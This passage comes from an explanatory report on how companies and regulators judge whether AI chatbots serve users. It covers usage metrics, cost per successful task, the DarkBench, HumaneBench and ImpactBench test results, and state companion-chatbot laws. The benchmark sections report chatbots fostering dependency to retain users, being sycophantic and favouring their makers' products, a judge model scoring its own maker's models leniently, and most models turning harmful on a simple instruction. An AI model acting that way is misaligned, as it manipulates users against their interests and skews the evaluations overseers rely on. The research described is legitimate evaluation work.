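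OpenAI does restrict the use of its models because of other risks. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model had to pass tests of whether it respects safety and security boundaries before staff could use it widely. OpenAI also paused noncompliant internal work until it met the new safeguards. This safeguard changed decisions, but OpenAI adopted it because the model was so capable at hacking. The card also includes a rule that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age, and reports a better score on emotional reliance for users under 18. It doesn't give a minimum score for release.

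### Evidence that takes months

A company can keep a random group of users on an old version for months to see whether an early gain lasts. YouTube and Facebook found the slow reversals this way, and Pinterest found that most of its gain from badges faded. These groups protect well against a misleading two-week result. But companies often use them to track the same usage figures for longer, which doesn't help if those figures are the wrong thing to measure.

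A company can measure something closer to its mission by asking users, weeks later, whether the help was any good. These delayed surveys fail most easily when they include only current users. Suppose 40 of 100 people got bad advice and 30 of those 40 stopped using the service. A survey of the remaining 70 would show 86% satisfied (60 of 70), when the true figure is 60%. The company also has to contact the people who left, and they have little reason to answer.

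Trials that measure outcomes can find effects that don't appear in usage logs. MIT Media Lab's *AI Nutrition Label* cites a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) in which sycophantic AI made people's real-world social interactions feel less satisfying. If that finding holds up, a chatbot could make its users' friendships less rewarding without losing return visits, and might even gain visits as a result.

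A trial is most likely to change a decision when the person deciding orders it first, as the University of Maryland's provost did. The usual problem is that trials are slow. The Tennessee trial of Khan Academy took two school years, whereas OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in May and June 2026 and replaced it in August. By the time a trial ends, the version it tested may no longer exist. Trials are more useful for testing design choices that outlast a version, such as whether a chatbot reminds people to take breaks.

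### Judging AI by finished work

In January 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, was citing record numbers of daily and weekly users. By July, in OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), she was advising businesses to judge AI by "work accomplished". She writes that the market had long judged software by adoption, such as active users. She proposes asking whether AI completes work that matters, what each successful task costs, how far people can depend on the result, and whether each dollar buys more as use grows.

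The second question has a simple formula:

cost per successful task = full cost of the work / tasks that met the standard

The full cost of using an AI model includes the staff time spent checking and redoing its work. Suppose a legal team has two models review 100 contracts each. The first costs $20 to run and $980 in staff time, and 80 of its reviews are good enough, so each successful review costs $12.50. The second costs $100 to run and $665 in staff time, and 90 of its reviews are good enough, so each successful review costs $8.50, which makes it the better buy even though it costs five times as much to run.

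More usage doesn't necessarily improve the score in this calculation, and repeated attempts at a job make it worse, even though they earn the seller more when customers pay by use. Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* describes a company that accidentally ran up a bill of half a billion dollars for Anthropic's Claude in a month, an extreme example of why activity is a poor measure. Axios also points out that OpenAI's models are among the most expensive, so OpenAI gains if customers stop comparing prices. Many customers have drawn a different conclusion from the same reasoning and send routine work to the cheapest model that can do it.

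Friar tells businesses to begin by defining what "done" means for one kind of work. This step is the most open to gaming. For example, a support team might count a problem as resolved when the chatbot closes the conversation. But at least a manager can reopen a sample of cases, and a customer will complain if the refund never arrives.

Someone who talks to a chatbot about a failing marriage has no such arrangement. "Done" could mean sleeping that night, apologizing the next day or leaving within the year, and the person may not know which of these would be best. No company record shows what happened at home. Only the user judges the result, and they may be upset at the time.

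The meaning of Friar's "needs escalation" category depends on the setting. In business, a task needs escalation when a person has to step in and finish it, and each such case makes the AI look less useful. But when someone is in distress, getting a friend or a doctor involved may be the best thing the chatbot does, and a company that applied the business scorecard unchanged would count that as a failure.

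Some personal conversations have a result that a company can check. If a chatbot helps someone book a medical appointment, the company can follow up to find out whether they went. For other personal conversations, the company has to rely on testing how the chatbot behaves.

### Outside tests of chatbots

Independent researchers have built several tests of whether chatbots protect users' interests. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts, some handwritten and some AI-generated, designed to draw out six categories of manipulative or harmful behavior. The researchers derived these categories mainly from the incentives of chatbots sold by subscription. One category, user retention, covers attempts to build a sense of friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. The researchers tested 14 models and had three of them judge all 9,240 answers.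 The Gemini judge was easier on Gemini models than the other two judges were when assessing whether models favored their makers' products.

On average, the models showed the tested behavior in 48% of conversations. The rate was 77% for user retention and 13% for sycophancy. User retention ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Meta's Llama 3 70B. Anthropic's models had the lowest overall averages, at 30–36%, but a buyer who looked only at those averages would miss that Claude 3 Opus scored 84% on user retention, the same as GPT-4o.

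The prompts invited bad behavior, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary conversations. The models are also old, and the researchers tested them without the standing instructions that companies add to their products. Kran and colleagues write that some models are "explicitly designed" to favor their developers' products, but the models' answers alone can't establish intent.

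HumaneBench, released in November 2025 by a group called Building Humane Technology, tested how easily instructions can make chatbots harm their users. ForkLog reports that all 15 models behaved acceptably by default. When given a simple instruction to disregard human well-being, 67% became actively harmful. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still behaved acceptably. TechCrunch's *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human well-being* gives GPT-5 the top score for long-term well-being, 0.99, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.89. xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash tied for the lowest score on respecting users' attention and being honest, −0.94.

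HumaneBench is most relevant to companion apps, whose owners can build on another company's model and write their own instructions. It found GPT-5.1 among the safest when compared with rival models, while OpenAI's own system card found one version of GPT-5.1 worse on emotional reliance than the previous month's model. Both findings can be true, and a company that wanted good publicity could choose which one to quote.

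A newer test, ImpactBench, is the largest of these. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes 48,540 conversations between ten models and simulated adults and teenagers, who put pressure on the model over several turns. An AI judge then decided whether the model had shown a particular good or bad behavior. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues report that models showed the good behavior in 68.7% of tests but avoided the bad one in only 53.1%. The gap between the best and worst models was much larger for avoiding harm (38.6 points) than for being helpful (15.9 points).

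In emotional conversations, models avoided soliciting continued engagement only 1.7% of the time. This figure probably reflects one success in 60 conversations, since each behavior was tested in six scenarios on ten models. Even in such a small sample, 59 failures are hard to attribute to chance. The definition of soliciting engagement is a more serious concern. A chatbot that asks a distressed person a follow-up question is in some sense soliciting engagement, but a good counselor would ask one too. MIT Media Lab says that several definitions remain under review.

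ImpactBench has better evidence for its scoring than many such tests. In a sample reviewed by outside experts, the majority expert judgment matched the AI judge's 83.3% of the time, though the experts often disagreed with one another. Model rankings also changed depending on how much weight each part received, a problem shared by the weighted launch score. The researchers acknowledge that a good score doesn't show that people who use the model end up better off.

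Outside tests make it harder for a company to choose its own questions, but they become less informative if companies train on them. Kran and colleagues suggest using DarkBench's prompts to train manipulative behavior out of models. That may well improve the models, but a better score on the same prompts would then be weak evidence that they behave better elsewhere. None of the three projects has reported that a company delayed a launch because of its score.

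### Laws on companion chatbots

Research on chatbots has had a more visible effect on lawmakers. MIT Media Lab reports that its researchers' earlier work helped inspire California's SB 243, the first broad state law on companion chatbots, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) explains that under SB 243, a company must tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to a chatbot, and recommend a break every three hours. California's rules on manipulative engagement are weaker than those Washington and Oregon adopted in March 2026. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) calls the two newer laws a next generation that extends to engagement optimization and design.

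Washington's law requires reminders every three hours for adults, and every hour for minors, that the chatbot isn't human, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. Companies must also take reasonable measures to prevent techniques that draw minors into an emotional relationship with the chatbot or prolong one. National Law Review lists prompting a child to come back as one such technique. IAPP's *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate* also lists mimicking a romantic partnership and asking for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship".

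These rules address tactics that researchers have found in companion apps. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) calls them relationship-based deceptive patterns, meaning designs that exploit people's impulse to tend a relationship to get them to act in ways that benefit the product. The study also found that companion platforms were developing ways to make money from the interaction, including limits on how much a user can talk. If users can pay to remove such a limit, it could look like protection from overuse while encouraging them to buy more time.

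A legal ban has an advantage over a company's own policy because a product manager can't waive it to get users to return more often. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), Oregon's law also lets people sue for $1,000 per violation. One violation would cost more than a customer pays for ChatGPT's Go plan in ten years. If a court counted each message to each child as a separate violation, sending a prohibited notification to 50,000 children could cost $50 million.

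The laws leave large gaps. Washington's protections against manipulation apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor or aims the chatbot at minors, which may discourage companies from finding out users' ages. The lonely adults in much of the research get only the reminders and the rules on suicide and self-harm. Hunton notes that the law excludes general virtual assistants, which could lead to disputes about chatbots like ChatGPT that people use for both office work and companionship.

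It is too early to judge whether the two stronger laws change decisions, because they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Companies will also find it easier to remove a listed technique than to stop wanting its effect. A company that drops a message asking a child to come back can keep its target for daily users, and its staff can look for another technique the law doesn't mention.
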